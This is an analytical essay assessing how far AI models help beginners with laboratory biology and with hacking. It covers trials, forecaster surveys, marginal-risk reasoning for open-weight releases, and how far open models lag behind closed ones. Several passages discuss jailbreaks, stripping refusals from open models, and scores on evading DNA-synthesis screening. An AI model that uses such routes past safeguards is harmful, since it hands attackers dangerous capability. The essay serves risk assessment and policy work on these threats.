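One reading of Active Site's result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which no chatbot can supply. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills, including the muscle memory needed for delicate procedures, from hands-on mentors rather than from reading. On this view, better models will not help beginners much, because a lack of information is not what holds them back.

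Some of the trial's evidence fits the idea that participants lacked hands-on skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if people needed to see a technique performed. More than 80% of each group failed at virus production, which is mostly bench work. Of the 29 people who approached the cloning task correctly, 17 still failed.

But the results across tasks are nearly the opposite of what this argument predicts. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it, and models helped most clearly on this task. The models failed most badly on a computer-based step that takes no manual skill.

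The YouTube finding also suggests that a good video can partly teach tacit knowledge that once required an apprenticeship. Revill and Jefferson made a similar argument about biological weapons programmes, that information and communications technology has partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey go further in claiming that models can put such knowledge into words, but the trial gives this claim only weak support.

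A lack of hands-on skill therefore seems to be an obstacle, but not the only one. The trial cannot measure how large an obstacle it is, because nobody has tested beginners who receive only correct advice.

### Did the participants use the models badly?

A trial like this measures the combined ability of a model and its user. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the study, warns that the trial may therefore underestimate what the models could do in practice. Many people are slow to learn to use AI well, and outsiders can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

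The trial showed signs of this. People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask why an experiment looks wrong. Over the eight weeks, their belief that the models were helping declined, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Beginners also ask worse questions than the specialists who write benchmarks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models performed much worse on poorly written prompts than 2026 models do. The same weakness appeared on written tasks, where the best model alone often outscored beginners who could consult it.

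I think this explanation and the one about wrong advice are partly the same, because the beginners gave the models worse information than a specialist would have and accepted some mistakes that a specialist would have rejected. Training the users would help, but so would a model that prompts them for missing information and makes fewer mistakes.

### Would newer models do better?

The trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and newer models have improved quickly at the step where those failed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so they think future trials could find greater uplift. This fits with the jailbreak study, in which Opus 4.6, without a jailbreak, scored 97% on a benchmark of DNA cloning planning.

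Someone who gets correct advice on choosing materials may still fail at the next step. Giving an old conversation to a new model also does not show what the user would have done with the new answer. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models.

Tests of the models alone give mixed evidence about how well people using them would do in the laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it.

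Those were research decisions with no established answer, so they were probably harder than anything in Active Site's trial, where the methods are standard. They are more relevant to someone developing something new than to a beginner following a known procedure. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, is closer to a beginner's needs. Its 100 tasks require agents to interpret raw data from routine laboratory work, which often involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, but it does not test the people the agents would be helping.

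### Trained users

All of these trials recruited beginners, who may be the wrong people to study. People with a biology degree and some laboratory experience can already do much of the bench work and may need help with only one or two steps. They are also better able to notice bad advice, one of the main things that held back Active Site's beginners. Past attackers have often had training. For example, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in the sciences.

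If trained people benefit first, a trial that measures only whether beginners succeed will reveal the danger late. But beginners vastly outnumber biologists, so even a small improvement in their chances could matter more in total. Trained people may also gain less from a model, because they could have solved many of the problems without one.

In Active Site's sample, previous biology experience did not significantly change how much the models helped with cell culture. But everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, so this result is almost no evidence about graduates. General ability mattered more than experience. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Having the models was associated with a similar increase, of 1.8 times.

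No published laboratory trial appears to compare trained people with and without a model. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success at novel research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before anyone knew them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table shows the median predictions for completing all three core tasks.

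| Group | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, mostly because they overestimated beginners. This counts somewhat against the idea that specialists know best how hard their work is for outsiders. However, their median forecasts imply a ratio of 1.3 for the models' relative effect, close to the trial's pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Neither comparison is very firm, because there were only 17 virologists.

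The result slightly lowered respondents' estimates of risk. Their initial median estimate was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidental releases, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

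That seems a reasonable response to a trial with nine successes. Based on respondents' answers, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without.

The respondents did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for the model group's success rate was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They may have relied too heavily on the first result. In a trial of this size, each extra success raises the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so 7% would mean one or two more successes than in 2025. The respondents also did not yet know that many cloning attempts had failed because of a wrong choice made on a computer.

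### Trials that lag behind the models

The trial would be affordable to repeat. It cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. People who can run such a trial are scarcer than the money, since this one took a team of four more than a year.

The timing of trials is harder to fix, because developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's participants were still working in the laboratory. METR therefore proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from releases, and using them to check whether the faster benchmarks still predict what people can do. It also wants developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to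 build.

This schedule relies on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, which they cannot do once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

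## What open-weight models without safeguards already provide

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, with or without its refusals, whatever its developer later decides. These models therefore set a minimum for what an attacker can get. Some developers now judge a new model by how far it exceeds that minimum, so a correct answer about a dangerous virus hardly counts if a free model would have given the same one. This test is reasonable for a single release, but it can miss growth in the total danger. In cybersecurity, open models can now do work that only restricted models could do in the spring of 2026.

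### Marginal contribution

A model's marginal contribution is what it adds to the resources its user already has, such as books, search engines and models that anyone can download. It is uplift measured against a baseline that includes other AI models. If $R$ stands for those resources and $M$ for the new model, the contribution is

$$\Delta = P(\text{success} \mid R + M) - P(\text{success} \mid R)$$

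The result depends heavily on what $R$ includes. Suppose 2% of people succeed at a task with books and a search engine, 10% succeed when they also have a good open-weight model, and 11% succeed when they have the new model as well. The two models together add nine percentage points to a 2023 baseline of books and search, but the new model adds only one point to a 2026 baseline that already includes the open-weight model. Anthropic, which uses a 2023 baseline, and Reflection AI, which uses a rival open model, could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model even if they agreed on all the facts.

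### The argument that the answer is already available

The case for ignoring an accurate answer has three premises:

1. The same content exists elsewhere.
2. The people who would misuse it could get it there with about as much effort.
3. The other source will stay available whatever this developer does.

If all three are true, withholding the answer protects nobody.

The content premise is often true of individual facts, as Google's biologists said of the Gemini transcripts. It is less often true of a whole plan, because someone who has found 30 relevant papers still has to decide which parts to combine and which paper to believe when two conflict.

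The premise about effort is weak when the alternative is a library or a search engine. Finding and assembling information, adapting it to the user's situation and correcting their mistakes all help the user. In AISI's planning trial, people with models wrote feasible protocols more often than people with only the internet.

A plan still has to be carried out in the laboratory, where models did not significantly improve beginners' overall success. This limits how useful the help is to a beginner. But Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed and breadth. An answer that tells a virologist nothing new could therefore still help a graduate in a neighbouring field.

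The effort premise is much stronger when the alternative is another model, which can also find, assemble and adapt information, but that model has to be about as good at the task. Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that freely available models had closed the gap in hacking. But *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, contradicts this. GLM-5.2, probably the best open model at the time, achieved 21.4% of the possible capabilities on *ExploitBench*, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

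The last premise is true of models people have already downloaded, but it does not cover the next one. If each of 20 releases raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% relative to the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Together, the releases multiply the chance by

$$1.05^{20} \approx 2.7$$

A model that is no better than its rivals can also help a user if it makes different mistakes. Two models that each solve 60% of a set of problems would together solve 84% if their errors were independent. Real models share much of their training data, so the gain would be smaller. The user also needs to recognise the right answer, which is much easier when the answer is code.

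Marginal contribution is therefore a sensible measure for a developer deciding whether to release one more model, but a government deciding how much protection a country needs should consider the total contribution of all available models.

### The Beam comparison

Reflection AI applied this reasoning to Beam in November 2026. It rated the model "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, which under its safety framework means that a model does not materially expand threats relative to comparable open-weight models. The biological rating relied partly on Beam's position among 13 open-weight models.

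| Test | Beam | Highest score | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 8th |
| World-Class Bio | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 8th |
| Virology, text questions | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | Joint 3rd |
| Human pathogens | 61% | 61% (Beam) | 1st |
| Dividing DNA sequences for assembly | 82.1% | 100% (three models) | 11th |
| Getting past DNA-synthesis screening | 27.9% | 46.2% (Kimi K3) | 11th |

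These results support the claim that Beam is typical of its group. It ranked first only on the test closest to misuse, where it led GLM-5.2 by 0.3 points, a difference well within chance on 100 questions. The screening result looks more worrying if an attacker can retry, because counting Beam's best of three attempts on each sequence raised its score to 51.6%, the fifth highest.

All 13 models scored at least 48.3% on the human-pathogen questions, while the median expert scored below 31%. Finding that a model is no worse than the others in this group is therefore not very reassuring.

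Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used only an early version of Beam, and ten used only Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average falls to about 1.1.

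The company acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant and concluded that neither model offers beginners material uplift. The trial cannot establish that, because it had no comparison group working without a model. It is also too small to rule out rare successes. If none of ten Beam users gets a high score, the true rate of high scores could still be as high as about 26%.

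Refusals may also have lowered Beam's score. On BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Someone who downloads Beam can remove those refusals, so a fair comparison would use versions of both models without them.

The verdict that Beam adds little still seems right, mainly because Kimi K3 was already available. Kimi K3 clearly beat Beam on two of the four knowledge tests, molecular biology and World-Class Bio, and came within two points of it on the other two. But the same method would also have led to the approval of many of the releases in the baseline, because each would have been compared with the others.

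### What remains once refusals are gone

Many open models refuse so few hazardous requests that removing their refusals changes little. Ten of the 13 models in the Beam comparison refused at most 35.9% of the high-risk biological requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in its tests. In CAISI's tests, however, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that lacked such framing. For models like these, scores under ordinary conditions are already close to those of an unrestricted model, and Mindgard's jailbreak of Kimi made less new output available than the headlines implied.

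OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the best-known worst-case study, examined the company's own gpt-oss models before their release. The researchers tried to make the models as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which is a harsher test than removing refusals. The altered models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. They may have slightly increased the biology capability available from open models, but they did not substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

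That reassurance applied to mid-2025. Open models have since improved a great deal, and the evidence on current ones is thinner. Zabihi and Pelaseyed found no consistent gain or loss on security tasks in two models altered to remove refusals, which suggests that removing refusals need not reduce ability. Jailbreaking can reduce ability more, since CAISI found that public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI did not test a version without refusals and describes its misuse results as a lower bound. There appears to be no published measurement of how well the best open models of late 2026 perform in biology or chemistry with their refusals removed.

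### How far open models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the general lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

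Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones are mostly longer for hacking than for general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its studies, gives a general lag of four months for early 2026. For hacking, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

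| Estimate | Open model | General lag | Hacking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | – |
| Epoch AI, May and October | Best open models; GLM-5.3 for hacking | 4 months | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | – | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | About 4 months |

With a lag this short, a result from a restricted model is an early warning about what everyone will have. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to it because it could write exploits. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, now had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but an outside test supports their finding. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI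 can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to produce working exploits for six recent Firefox releases before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the open model, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as a closed model from June, a lag of about five months. AISI tested both on three new simulated networks with stronger security than its earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network AISI tried. If the lag remains four to seven months, an open model will match the hacking ability of November's Mythos 5.2 between March and June 2027.

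Such a forecast could be wrong by months. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the sudden jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Raschka also counts time from when a closed model becomes publicly available, and laboratories may have reached the same score earlier in private.

Someone who downloads a model's weights may also lack the hardware to run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with specialised chips, and Kimi K3 is larger, with nearly three trillion parameters. An attacker can rent such hardware, but that costs money and leaves records. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best closed models within a year or less.

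### Why one lag does not fit every danger

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag further in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. The two used different tests and models, so the disagreement may reflect differences in measurement more than in hacking ability. A general figure can also hide a large gap in hacking ability. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index at release, but in a joint British and American test it scored 32.2% on hacking, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

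Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can tune their models to public tests. The lag also depends on the length of the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, although it tested few long attacks.

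Biology has no lag estimate as careful as those for hacking, but the SecureBio tests allow a rough one. On routine molecular biology, Kimi K3 scored 59.3%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio had tested Sol in June, a month before Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights. On World-Class Bio, which requires rarer knowledge, Kimi K3 scored 47.9%, below the 53.2% GPT-5.5 scored in April. The lag in biology therefore seems to range from about one month to more than three, depending on the test. Different teams ran and graded the tests, so these figures are approximate. There seems to be no published estimate for chemistry.

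### Removing hacking material from Kimi's training

A developer can also deliberately widen the gap in one field. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before release. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says the company wanted to keep the model's general coding skill without raising the limit of open models' hacking ability.

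Moonshot says it reduced the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the released model still solved 81% of the tasks in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A version trained without the reduction solved 90.5%, and the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The reduction therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker who can retry freely would need only about 12% more attempts per success, unless the released model can no longer do the lost tasks at all.

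The cut makes more sense as an attempt to limit what the model added to the capabilities already available in open models. Moonshot measured 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, so releasing the uncut Kimi would have set a new high among open models, which the released version did not do. But on AISI's simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach the level of Mythos 5. Moonshot may have avoided raising the open-model high on its own test while still raising it for longer attacks.

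Later training can also restore some of what a developer leaves out. Chan and colleagues describe Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers later trained it further and gave it a modest ability to identify virus variants that evade immunity. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is unknown how quickly further training could restore the missing 9.5 points.
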